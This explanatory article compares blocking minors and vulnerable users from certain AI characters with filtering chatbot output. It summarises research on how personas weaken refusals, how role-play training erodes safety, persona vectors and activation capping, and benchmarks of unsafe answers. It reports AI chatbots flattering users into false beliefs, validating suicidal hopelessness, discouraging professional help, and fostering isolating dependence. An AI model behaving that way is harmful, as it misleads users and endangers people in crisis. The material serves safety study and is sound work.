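# Limiting which AI characters vulnerable users can reach, compared with filtering what the characters say

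## What it means to restrict characters instead of content

A character chatbot is a program that converses in the voice of a particular figure, such as a wizard from a novel or a boyfriend in the mafia. Its replies come from a large language model, a system that has learned from huge quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives. Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021, popularised the format by letting users write characters and publish them for others to talk to. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) puts the number of these characters at 18 million by 2025, while the company referred to hundreds of millions in its guidelines of May 2026.

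A service that wants to protect children or vulnerable adults can let everyone talk to every character but block sentences that are sexual, violent or likely to encourage self-harm. It can also prevent some users from reaching certain characters. Character.AI's guidelines described both methods. According to ConductAtlas' *Under-18 Restricted AI Model*, an archived copy of the wording, under-18s got a separate model with stricter checks on its text, and "teen users are only able to access a narrower set of Characters".

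That wording was still in place in May 2026, although the company had gone much further by closing open-ended chat to everyone under 18 from November 25, 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) expected it to lose about a tenth of its 20 million users as a result. Character.AI explained that regulators had asked how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", so the concern was about teenagers' relationships with characters as well as what the characters said. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety and age checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

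### How a service makes a character

A persona is the identity, traits and manner that a language model takes on in a conversation. A character is a named persona that a service offers to its users, usually written by another user. The writer explains how the model should play the part in a text called the character definition.

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes the form that users filled in to create a character on Character.AI. Only a name and a greeting were required. The name could be up to 20 characters long, and the greeting, which opens every new chat, up to 4,096. Users could also add a tagline of up to 50 characters, a description of up to 500, and backstory and instructions of up to 32,000. They could keep the backstory and instructions private.

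Kieserman and colleagues made 40 copies of one character, put the age 21 into a single field of each (tagline, description, greeting or long definition), and asked every copy how old it was. Thirty-nine gave the right age and one refused to answer, so text in all four fields reached the model. They then made 50 copies with contradictory ages in different fields. No field consistently determined the answer, and copies with more contradictions were more likely to give an age that appeared nowhere in their definition. The test used only one question and one character, but it matters for rating characters because a reviewer who reads only the name and tagline misses nearly all of the text that steers the replies. On Storychat, another character service, the short public biography never reaches the model, so a harmless character may have an alarming biography, or the reverse.

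The service puts the definition in the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation and is not normally visible to the user. The underlying model stays the same. Chai's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a manual for developers who submit models to the Chai app, calls the model the "engine" for about five million characters, each made up of a name, a persona text and a sample conversation.

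Some developers also train a model for role-play by showing it examples of a character's speech or rewarding replies that stay in character. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) notes that this makes the model portray characters more faithfully but takes too much data and computing power for characters that users invent in a few minutes. Most user-made characters are therefore only text, which makes them easy to create and easy to withhold individually.

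"Persona" has a second meaning on these services. In *Character Book*, its guide for creators, Character.AI uses the word for a profile of details and preferences that the *user* fills in and the character responds to. Users often use it to play someone else. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) notes that the boy whose mother sued Character.AI in 2024 after his death was playing a character himself when he spoke to a *Game of Thrones* character. Limits on the service's characters don't cover the roles that users play.

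### From the choice of a character to the reply

A fifteen-year-old who searches such an app for a mafia boyfriend will get results. Kieserman and colleagues found that 8% of the 1,468 most popular characters they studied were mafiosi or other members of organised crime.

Before the results appear, the service can establish or estimate the user's age. This is called age assurance, and its methods range from asking for a birthday to checking an identity document. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18 rather than verifying the user's age. Every later safeguard that treats minors differently depends on the resulting account status.

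When a user taps a character's name, the service decides whether to load that character's definition. It has to make this check when the character is opened, and not only in the search results, because Character.AI also allowed "unlisted" characters, which did not appear in searches but opened for anyone who had the link.

If the character loads, the server assembles the prompt. Character.AI published a simple template, which is still available in a Chinese translation of its engineering post, *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*. The template starts with system instructions that give the model its name, followed by the messages so far, and its last line is the character's name and a colon. The model then continues the text from there. Models can take in only a limited amount of text, so the software can drop the oldest messages when a chat grows too long.

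What the model writes depends on both the character's definition and how the developer trained the model. In December 2024 Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers, which it said it had built to steer away from sensitive or suggestive replies (Axios, *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit*, 2024). The mafia boyfriend could then behave differently for a teenager than for an adult, even with the same definition. Such training affects every character at once, whereas withholding a definition removes only one.

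Before the boy sees the reply, the service can still decide **what text it lets through**, usually with a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories such as "allowed" and "not allowed". The training and the text check apply again at every turn, but the choice of persona normally happens once per conversation. A mistake in that choice therefore exposes him to the character for as long as he stays, while a mistake in the text check lets through a single message.

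### What counts as a gate and what counts as a filter

A persona gate is a rule that determines which characters or persona settings a user can reach, based on the user's status and the service's records about the character. It acts before the model writes anything in that role. An output filter is a system that checks the text of a conversation at every turn and blocks or replaces what breaks a rule, whoever is speaking. Company language blurs the two. In the terms of service that ConductAtlas archived, Character.AI wrote that it applied "filters" to remove characters on sensitive or mature topics, which is a gate. Parents and experts seem to find the distinction natural, as *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) groups their proposals into measures on the system and its characters and measures on the interaction.

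Some rules are hard to classify. A useful test is to check which characters a rule would stop from saying a harmless sentence, such as "I missed you today", to a teenager. The rule restricts content if it stops every character, and it restricts a persona if it stops a girlfriend but allows a grandmother in a story to say it.

A general assistant such as ChatGPT has no catalogue of characters to lock, but it can still be barred from acting as a minor's girlfriend. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a mode that starts automatically for users who say they are under 18 or appear to be, and that blocks romantic and sexualised role-play. CW Pakistan reported that the ban covers acting as a girlfriend or boyfriend even inside a fictional story. By the test above, this is a persona restriction, because even an innocent line breaks the rule when ChatGPT says it as a girlfriend.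 However, OpenAI has no stored girlfriend character to withhold, so the model has to refuse the role each time a user proposes it, and it can fail to do so.

Other rules in the same mode restrict content. ChatGPT may not use terms of endearment with teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), and that applies to anything it writes. Google's "persona protections" for young users of its Gemini assistant also combine character and content restrictions.

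A user can also ask an assistant, halfway through a chat about homework, to "be" a vampire who loves her. She defines the character in an ordinary message instead of opening one from a catalogue, so a gate that checks the catalogue does not apply. The service can run a classifier that recognises such requests or train the model to refuse them, and either method acts as a gate in the middle of the conversation. If the service does neither, only the output filter remains. Google appears to have chosen refusal for its youngest users, since Common Sense Media's *Gemini Under 13* reports that the assistant tells children it is a computer and will not pretend to be someone else. Character services have the same problem with characters they have approved. Character.AI's guide warned creators that a character might follow the user's lead into something quite different from what they had designed.

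Settings that change a persona without naming a character are the most awkward case. Teenagers on ChatGPT can choose a "friendly" style and turn up its warmth and enthusiasm. Traits and manner are part of a persona, so a rule that locked those settings for minors would be a persona gate. A lock on the accent colour, which teenagers can also change, would not be, because the colour is only decoration. OpenAI leaves the settings open and instead forbids the model to imply that it has feelings. Torney and Radesky argue in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that these choices may conflict, because a warm voice can move a teenager whatever the model claims about itself. They had not yet tested the product. By definition, though, a service that gates only named characters leaves part of the persona ungated.

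### Who counts as vulnerable

Most existing gates are for minors, the obvious group. Google's stated reason, in *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people*, is that younger users are especially prone to forming strong emotional bonds with these systems. Minors are also among the keenest users. Blake and colleagues studied 4,172 members of Character.AI's official Discord, a chat forum, and found that half were between 13 and 17. Forum members are enthusiasts, so the share of minors among all users was probably much lower.

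Adults can be vulnerable too, because they are in a crisis or have come to depend heavily on a companion. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards* reported that the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man who killed himself, has sued Google, and that court documents describe Gemini playing his romantic partner. An age check would not have helped him. Kieserman and colleagues collected 830 Reddit posts about users' self-described addiction to chatbots.

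Deng and colleagues followed 102 adults, grouped by depression, loneliness and social anxiety, who chatted with role-play companions for a week and then went a week without them. The healthiest group stayed fairly stable. The other three felt better while they were chatting, but their moods swung more, and some had worse symptoms of depression after they stopped. Everyone in the study used the companions, so ordinary ups and downs may explain part of this. The researchers also excluded people with serious mental illness, who might have fared worse. They conclude that services should check new users for vulnerability as well as age. That is harder to build than an age check, because a user can become depressed months after opening an account.

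### Measuring mistakes

Any method of sorting characters, messages or users will get some of them wrong. Suppose a hypothetical catalogue has 1,000 characters, of which 100 are mature, meaning unsuitable for minors by the service's own standard. A classifier blocks minors from 120 characters, 80 of which are mature.

- Recall is the share of mature characters that the classifier catches: 80 of 100, or 80%.
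- Precision is the share of closed characters that deserved it: 80 of 120, or 67%.
- A false positive is a suitable character that the classifier closes by mistake, and here there are 40.

The 20 mature characters that stay open are false negatives. A catalogue of 18 million with the same proportions would have 360,000 of them.

Output filters block some harmless content and let through some content they are meant to block. One Reddit user complained that Character.AI's filter had begun to block cuddling and kissing, while another described a sex scene that had gone through. Blake and colleagues cite an analysis in which classifiers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, often labelled games of *Dungeons & Dragons* as harmful. A service that estimates users' ages can choose whether to risk treating adults as teens or teens as adults. OpenAI announced in *Updating our Model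 Spec with teen protections* (2025) that it would put users of uncertain age into the teen experience, so some adults have to prove their age to get out of it.

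## How a persona changes what the model does

Blocking teenagers from a character protects them only if that character would tell them something the same model wouldn't in another role. Researchers can test this by keeping the model fixed, changing the persona and comparing the replies. In 2023 Deshpande and colleagues did this with ChatGPT and found that some personas made its writing far more toxic. That version of ChatGPT has since been replaced, but newer experiments have found that personas also affect refusals and factual accuracy, and some of these experiments trace what happens inside the model.

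### From the definition to the next word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. If D is the character definition and C is the conversation so far, the probability of a reply made up of the tokens w₁ to wₙ is:

P(w₁, …, wₙ | D, C) = P(w₁ | D, C) × P(w₂ | D, C, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | D, C, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

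D appears in every term, so the definition can affect every word of the reply, even when the user asks about something the definition doesn't mention. Each word also affects the ones after it, so a small effect on the first few words can change the whole answer.

Suppose a girl tells a character defined as a possessive mafia boss that her mother wants her home by nine. The definition doesn't mention mothers or curfews. But the model has learned from a great deal of fiction, in which such men rarely accept such limits, so it is more likely to reply "Your mother doesn't decide that" when playing him than when playing a friendly librarian. The model has added a trait that neither the girl nor the character's writer stated.

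The same thing happens with trivial questions. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, after a hundred rounds of chat, for Minnie Mouse's home address. Without a persona, it answered that she lives in the world of Disney cartoons, often in Mickey's Toontown. As Juno MacGuff, the sarcastic pregnant teenager from the film *Juno*, it told the user that it wasn't a cartoon character's secretary and didn't hand out addresses.

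A model with no character definition still has a persona. It first learns to imitate all kinds of speakers by learning to continue all kinds of text. Its developers then train it to be one particular speaker, a helpful, harmless AI assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) treats this Assistant as one more character, though one with far more training. Developers teach the model to refuse dangerous requests while it is playing the Assistant, and this habit may not fully carry over to other characters.

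### How researchers find a trait inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations. In 2025 Anthropic researchers introduced "persona vectors", which are directions in these numbers that correspond to traits such as flattery. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Researchers collect answers in which the model shows the trait and answers in which it doesn't, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

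v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

Suppose a model has only two activations, which average (5, 2) when it flatters people and (1, 2) when it doesn't. The persona vector for flattery is the difference, (4, 0), so only the first activation is related to flattery. Real models have thousands of activations in each layer, but the subtraction is the same.

Developers can then "steer" the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations while it writes. A positive multiple strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Developers can also measure how far the activations lie along v, without changing them, to get a running estimate of how flattering the model is being.

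*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports such directions for eight traits in four opposing pairs, including hostile and patient, and callous and supportive. Steering towards the antisocial traits made the replies more hostile, while steering towards the kind ones made them more attuned to the user's feelings. The two traits in each pair had roughly opposite effects, although the method had extracted their directions separately. This suggests that a persona changes the substance of the model's answers as well as their style.

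### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues applied the method to whole characters, using three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and 275 roles, ranging from a gamer to an oracle. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered 240 questions under each, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged which answers were in character. The researchers averaged the activations for those answers to get one point in activation space for each role.

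The researchers then used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the points differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical figures such as bards and ghosts to professional ones such as reviewers and consultants. The roles' positions along it were nearly the same in every model, with correlations above 0.92, and the ordinary Assistant sat almost at the professional end. In Gemma, "romantic" was among the five roles closest to the fantastical end, which is a concern for services that offer many boyfriend characters.

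The Assistant Axis is also a difference between two averages, the ordinary Assistant's activations minus those across the fully played roles. To test its effect, the researchers told the models to play lawyers, debuggers and other roles close to the Assistant, then steered them away from the Assistant along the axis. When playing an economist without steering, Qwen identified itself as a language model from Alibaba. With some steering, it gave its birthplace as São Paulo. With stronger steering, its replies began to sound like a mystic's.

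The further a role takes the model from the Assistant, the more often the model tends to give harmful answers. The researchers started 2,750 conversations in different roles, followed each with 440 harmful questions, and found correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 between distance and the rate of harmful answers. Harmful answers were very rare near the Assistant end. But the model gave more of them as a demon than as an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant. A service that blocked characters by distance alone would therefore also block many benign ones.

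### Which characters refuse less

Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave seven models eight fictional personas, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the murderous computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*. They tested the models on 450 questions, some dangerous and some that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python script. At the start of a conversation, models with personas answered more of the dangerous questions and refused more of the harmless ones than the same models without personas. A persona therefore seems to make a model worse at telling dangerous questions from harmless ones, and a villain character that refuses a request isn't necessarily safe.

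The first of those results may look somewhat worse than it is, because the scoring counted only explicit refusals and treated any in-character reply that engaged with a question as an answer. For example, when asked how to "snipe" a politician, the Michael Scott character took it to mean exposing the politician's failings, which would not count as a refusal.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes simulated psychology experiments in which either of two personas, an angel or a demon, sharply reduced refusals compared with no persona. The difference between the two shows that a character's traits matter, but having any persona at all may also have an effect. The paper leaves this open and suggests testing personas that consist only of a name. If any role makes the model refuse less, a persona gate that blocks only villains leaves part of the problem in every character users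 can still reach.

Before the two-week study described earlier, Deng and colleagues interviewed 16 adults who use these services and concluded that the character's personality was one of three factors shaping users' safety. The others were users' existing depression, loneliness or anxiety, and the risky patterns their conversations fell into.

### Warm characters

A character's warmth can be harmful, although the need to restrict a devoted, sympathetic friend is much less obvious than the need to keep children away from HAL 9000.

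In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked both the warm models and the original models questions with checkable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common myths and conspiracy theories.

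The warm models were wrong more often than the originals, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. This was a large increase, since the originals made errors on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and it was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question. In one example, a user who is feeling down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm model says how sorry it is and agrees.

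To check whether any retraining would have done the same damage, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth probably caused the damage. Asking for warmth in the system prompt, which is closer to what a character definition does, had smaller and less consistent effects, but it still lowered one model's accuracy by as much as 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs.

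The evidence is mixed on whether warm models are also easier to talk into dangerous answers. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their models refused harmful requests about as often after warmth training as before. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) found that warmth training made models more vulnerable to deliberate attempts to get around their safeguards. These findings are compatible because a model may refuse a plain request but comply with one designed to get around its safeguards. Cheung and Yang also reduced this vulnerability by training on conversations in which a disagreeable user gets a warm, calming reply, so the weakness may come from the usual training examples rather than from warmth itself.

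The results are more mixed when a prompt alone sets the character. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, wrote 275 personas, used a personality questionnaire to measure how agreeable each one was, and had 13 small models play them in reply to 4,950 opinionated prompts. In nine models, the more agreeable personas agreed with users more often. In the largest model, with 20 billion parameters, they agreed less often.

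Most of the models agreed with users less often with a persona than without one. Llama 3.1 8B's agreement rate fell from 36% to about 5%. Some of this drop may be an artefact, because the researchers detected agreement by matching keywords, and a pirate persona can agree without using the expected words. But the result counts against the idea that every persona flatters users. A gate that targeted sycophancy would have to single out the agreeable characters, and it would need testing on the model the service uses.

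### Why training for role-play weakens refusals

Training a model can have larger side effects than giving it a character definition, because training changes its weights, the stored numbers it uses for everything it does. A definition changes only the model's input.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, trained 95 copies of Llama 3 8B, each to play a different character. The models' average role-play score rose from 19.6 to 27.3, but the share of harmful requests they refused fell from 98.5% to 74.8%, even though the training was meant only to improve their role-play. A likely reason is that the training examples reward staying in character but not refusing, so each adjustment can slightly weaken the earlier safety training.

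The loss depended heavily on the character. The copy trained to be Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, and Gaston refused 44.7%. Stephen Hawking refused 88.9% and Queen Catherine 94%.

To find out which training examples caused the harm, the researchers prompted the original model once to play the character and once to play the character while behaving unsafely. They marked an example as risky if the unsafe version favoured it more than the ordinary version did. They marked 41% of Gaston's examples and 20% of Hawking's. Gaston's risky lines tended to be the more abrasive and exaggerated ones.

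They then repeated the training with a penalty for drifting away from the original model on the risky examples. For ten characters played by Llama, the average refusal rate across three safety tests was:

| Version of the model | Harmful requests refused |
| --- | --- |
| Before role-play training | 95.1% |
| After ordinary role-play training | 73.0% |
| With the penalty on randomly chosen examples | 82.9% |
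| With the penalty on the risky examples | 87.1% |

This did not make the characters less convincing. Much of the benefit came from the penalty itself, since applying it to random examples recovered nearly ten points.

These models were small, and each learned to play a single character, whereas a commercial service usually runs thousands or millions of characters on one model. The exact figures won't apply to such a service, but the risk probably does, and it affects more characters. Training the shared model for role-play may weaken the refusals of the characters left open to children as well as those closed to them. A persona gate can't fix that, so the service has to fix it in training or catch the results in the output filter.

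### What happens as the conversation goes on

Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran conversations of more than 100 rounds and asked the models the test questions at ten points along the way. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about its life, and in others asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a four-day plan for Lyon. The models played their characters less faithfully as both kinds of conversation went on. The decline was noticeable by the seventh round when the user asked for ordinary help, but in the interviews a clear decline in the characters' manner appeared only near the end.

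As the characters faded, the models went back to refusing dangerous questions about as often as they did without a persona. Refusals of harmless questions fell in the task conversations but rose in the interviews. The researchers suggest that characters fade because their definition makes up a smaller share of the prompt as the conversation grows. The characters faded less in larger models.

A companion chat is more like the interviews than a request for a shortbread recipe, so its characters probably last through the conversation. Personas made the model more likely to answer dangerous questions, and this effect was greatest at the very beginning. That favours a safeguard that acts before the first message, such as a persona gate.

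Emotional conversations can push a model the other way. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in hundreds of conversations of up to 15 turns, without assigning the tested models a character. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user talked about emotional troubles or pressed them about their own consciousness. The user's latest message predicted well where the next reply would fall on the axis, so a painful disclosure can affect the very next reply.

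In one case, Qwen told a lonely simulated user that it would be with them forever, and did not encourage contact with other people when the user vowed to speak to nobody else. It also missed what may have been a reference to suicide. Nobody had asked Qwen to play a companion, so limiting which characters the user could reach would not have prevented these replies.

These conversations were simulated and the models were not the strongest available, but newer models drift too. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models at points along a real programming session of 1,242 turns. Seventeen lost at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale of how much they sounded like their usual selves, often by the first point measured. The change was mostly in manner. For example, a model would name a favourite programming language instead of explaining that it had no preferences. Inserting a short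 reminder of how the model should behave, just once, restored the usual manner in nearly every model on which it was tried.

Services can also keep a character consistent by inserting the full persona text again during a conversation, which reduces drift, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). This helps a tutor character stay patient, but it would presumably also prevent a cruel boyfriend character from becoming milder, as he otherwise might. A service that does this therefore has more reason to be careful about which characters it lets children open.

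### Limiting a persona from inside the model

Developers can also restrict how far a model moves from the Assistant, whatever character it is playing. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping. If h is the model's activations at some layer, v is the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest position on the axis that the developer will accept, the method replaces h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

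The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's current position on the axis. If v has length one and τ is 10, then at position 12 the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. At position 4 the minimum is −6, so the formula adds 6 units of v, which raises the position to 10.

The researchers set τ close to the ordinary Assistant's average position and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it with personas written to go along with harmful requests. Without the cap, these personas had produced harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time. The cap cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, and scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence didn't fall. When the researchers replayed the lonely user's messages with the cap on, Qwen was still supportive but pointed the user towards other people.

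A service could in principle apply such a cap only to minors, and the cap would work even when a user invents a character halfway through a chat. The service would need access to the model's internals, which it doesn't have if it rents the model from another company. The researchers tested the method on two open models without step-by-step reasoning, so its effect on the strongest current systems is unknown.

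They also did not measure whether capped characters are still enjoyable to talk to. Encouragingly, Qwen kept playing a crooked information broker under the cap while steering the user towards legal alternatives. But *Many Are My Names* (2026) found signs that models use some of the same internal features to distinguish the Assistant both from role-play characters and from storytellers, so a strict cap might make a model worse at fiction in general. It would also pull the angel back as far as the demon, because it acts on a character's distance from the Assistant regardless of whether the character is kind.

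## Estimating how much harm a limit on characters could remove

When a service blocks a teenager from a character, she may meet some of the same harm in the character she opens instead. The benefit of blocking therefore depends on how much of the harm is specific to the character rather than common to the whole service. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this on real services.

### Sixteen services and 3,200 characters

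The largest comparison is *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, which Wei, Zhang and Tyson presented at a security conference in February 2026. They chose 16 popular character services, ranging from Character.AI and JanitorAI, each with more than 100 million visits a month, to Botify AI, with about half a million. From each service they took the 100 most popular characters and another 100 at random from the default listing.

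The researchers split the same 5,000 questions among the 100 characters in each group, so each character answered 50. The questions covered 16 kinds of harm, including fraud, false beliefs, illegal activities and adult content. They asked each question twice in its own new chat and joined the answers, because some characters open with a fixed line whatever the user writes. A model called MD-Judge then rated each joined answer from 1 to 5, and those rated 3 or more counted as unsafe.

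On average, the services gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions. Ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 17.7% on the same questions without a character. The services ranged from 39% for LoveScape to 80% for Joyland, and Character.AI had the third-lowest rate. All ten general-purpose models stayed below 25%.

This gap may come from the models rather than the characters. Many services retrain their models for role-play and looser conversation, and Zhao and colleagues found that such training weakened refusals even in the copy that played Stephen Hawking. Some of the widest gaps were in unfair portrayals of groups and in common misconceptions, where the ordinary models were almost never unsafe and the services typically failed about 60% of the time. Even a benign character can repeat a myth about vaccines, so these failures look more like a weakness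 of the models.

The 65.1% comes from unusually hard questions, so it is not the share of ordinary replies that are unsafe. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *SALAD-Bench*, started with harmful questions that models often failed to refuse and rewrote them using known tricks for getting around safeguards. From about 240,000 candidates, they kept the 5,000 that drew unsafe answers from the most models. Wei and colleagues describe their test as close to ordinary use, which seems inconsistent with how these questions were made. Comparisons between services and between characters are more reliable, since all were tested with questions from the same set.

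The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with the researchers' labels on 85% of a sample of 500 answers, which is good enough for averages over thousands of answers but not for assessing a single character.

### How much the characters differ

Each character was asked only 50 questions, so chance alone would typically make characters on the same service differ from the average by about 7 percentage points. On all 16 services, the observed differences were larger than chance would produce, so the choice of character matters.

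To compare characters from different services, Wei and colleagues subtracted the service's average from each character's unsafe rate. They then averaged the results for characters with the same occupation, relationship to the user or personality:

| Type of character | Difference from the service's average |
| --- | --- |
| Villain, criminal, sex worker or adult content creator | more than +0.15 |
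| Cruel, vain or corrupt | about +0.13 |
| Enemy of the user | +0.08 |
| Illicit lover of the user | +0.07 |
| Friend of the user | −0.04 |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | about −0.10 |

On a service with the overall average of 65.1%, a typical villain would therefore give unsafe answers about 80% of the time and a humble character about 55%. A catalogue of only humble characters would still give unsafe answers about three times as often as the ordinary models. The 25-point gap between villains and humble characters is smaller than the 41-point gap between Joyland and LoveScape, so on this test the service a child uses matters more than the character she picks.

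Characters who liked the user were slightly safer than average, and those who disliked the user were less safe. This is weak evidence about whether devoted characters are suitable for teenagers, because the test consisted of single harmful questions and could not detect a character who slowly persuades a lonely boy to stop seeing his friends.

Popular characters gave more unsafe answers than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 services. The difference was statistically significant on eight services and reached 10 points. A limit that blocks only obscure characters therefore misses some of the worst ones, but blocking popular characters will meet more resistance from users.

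Nine services offered both ordinary characters and mature ones, which were allowed to produce adult content. The mature characters had higher unsafe rates on all nine services, and significantly higher rates on five, even though the researchers did not count adult content against them. This supports barring minors from mature characters. But characters that were not supposed to produce adult content still failed an average of 46% of the adult-content questions, and minors would still be able to reach those characters.

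The differences in safety between characters are regular enough that Wei and colleagues could train a program to predict which characters are less safe. Finding those characters is useful to the extent that keeping vulnerable users from reaching them would reduce harm.

### What closing a tenth of the chats would change

Suppose that a hypothetical service has an unsafe rate of 65.1%, and that a tenth of its chats are with characters whose rate is 80%. It closes those characters, and their users move to the remaining ones and ask the same questions as before. If a is the old average, s the share of chats that the gate closes and u the unsafe rate in those chats, the new average is:

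r = (a − s × u) / (1 − s) = (0.651 − 0.1 × 0.80) / 0.9 ≈ 0.634

Closing the characters behind a tenth of the service's chats has lowered its unsafe rate from 65.1% to 63.4%, which prevents about one unsafe answer in 40. Even if the closed characters had always given unsafe answers, the rate would have fallen only to 61.2%, because users move to other characters that also often give unsafe answers.

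The result looks better if the users stop chatting instead of moving, since all the unsafe answers they would have received then disappear. It also improves as the gate closes more. The table keeps the closed characters at 80%:

| Share of chats closed | New unsafe rate if users move | Unsafe answers prevented if users move | Unsafe answers prevented if users stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 63.4% | 3% | 12% |
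| 25% | 60.1% | 8% | 31% |
| 50% | 50.2% | 23% | 61% |

Real users will do some of each. A service that lowered its rate of unsafe answers to the ordinary models' 17.7% would prevent 73% of those answers without blocking any characters. It might not reach that rate while keeping its role-play entertaining, but a safer model could still prevent many more unsafe answers than blocking a few characters would.

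A gate prevents a much larger share of unsafe answers if the rest of the service is safe. Suppose the closed characters still give unsafe answers 80% of the time and account for a tenth of chats, but all the others do so only 2% of the time. The same gate now lowers the average rate from 9.8% to 2%, preventing about 80% of unsafe answers. A gate can therefore be a very good addition to a safe model, though it is a poor substitute for one.

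This calculation should use the share of chats, not the share of characters, because blocking thousands of villains that nobody talks to would have no effect. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) plots how much of that service's chat goes to its top characters, and any service can make the same plot from its own logs.

The example also assumes that people ask every character the same things. In practice, users probably ask a torturer for violent stories more often than they ask a librarian, so the differences between characters may be larger in real chats than in Wei and colleagues' test. Larger differences would favour the gate, but its benefit can't exceed the limit of 61.2% in the first example unless the remaining characters are safer than assumed.

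### Three characters on the same model

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a vulnerable person confides in a character, which a benchmark of single questions can't show. Most of the researchers work at the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency. They used a method called MIRROR-Eval to test three Character.AI characters: a best friend, a bullying cheerleader and a therapist. All three ran on the service's default model.

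Another AI model played six users in a suicidal crisis, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. The user was thinking about suicide in half of the conversations and planning it in the other half. Each chatbot had 120 conversations of 20 turns. A third model, GPT-5.4, marked nine kinds of harmful behaviour in the replies, such as agreeing that the user's situation was hopeless or discouraging professional help. The researchers classed a conversation as "high-intensity" harm if it had at least five marks.

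| Chatbot | Conversations with high-intensity harm |
| --- | --- |
| Character.AI, Therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, Bully | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, Best Friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The Bully did serious harm in 104 conversations, the Best Friend in 102, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12. Blocking the Bully while leaving the Best Friend available would have made almost no difference to how often these users were harmed.

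The companion apps also rarely directed users to crisis help, a shared failing that has little to do with any one character's personality. Replika and the three Character.AI characters together did so in 5% of conversations about suicidal thoughts and 18% of those about suicide plans, compared with 83% and 97% for the four general assistants.

Five marks is a low threshold for chatbots that averaged between 12 and 17 per conversation, so the percentages might not reflect differences in severity. But the averages don't support closing the Bully either. When the user was planning suicide, the Best Friend averaged 21.2 marks, the Bully 19.7 and the Therapist 17.9.

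Who the user was mattered much more. In the planning conversations, the companion apps averaged 8.9 marks with a 26-year-old woman and 29.2 with the widow. The widow's conversations with the Best Friend were nearly as bad as those with the Bully, at 31.0 and 33.4 marks. Identifying which users are in a crisis may therefore protect them better than sorting characters into kind and unkind.

The experiment doesn't show why Character.AI did so badly. Liao and colleagues did not test its model without a character, so they can't separate the effect of playing any role from the effect of the model's training. They leave open whether training, system prompts or other parts of the product are responsible. Grok was nearly as harmful in its default mode, without a chosen character, so a service can reach similar rates of harm without a catalogue of characters.

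There are other reasons for caution. Six experts approved the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but their approval does not show that GPT-5.4 applied them correctly to the conversations. The simulated users were written for Singapore, and some mixed English with local expressions that American models may handle less well. Character.AI had by then closed open-ended chat to minors, so the simulated teenagers were presumably talking to the adult version.

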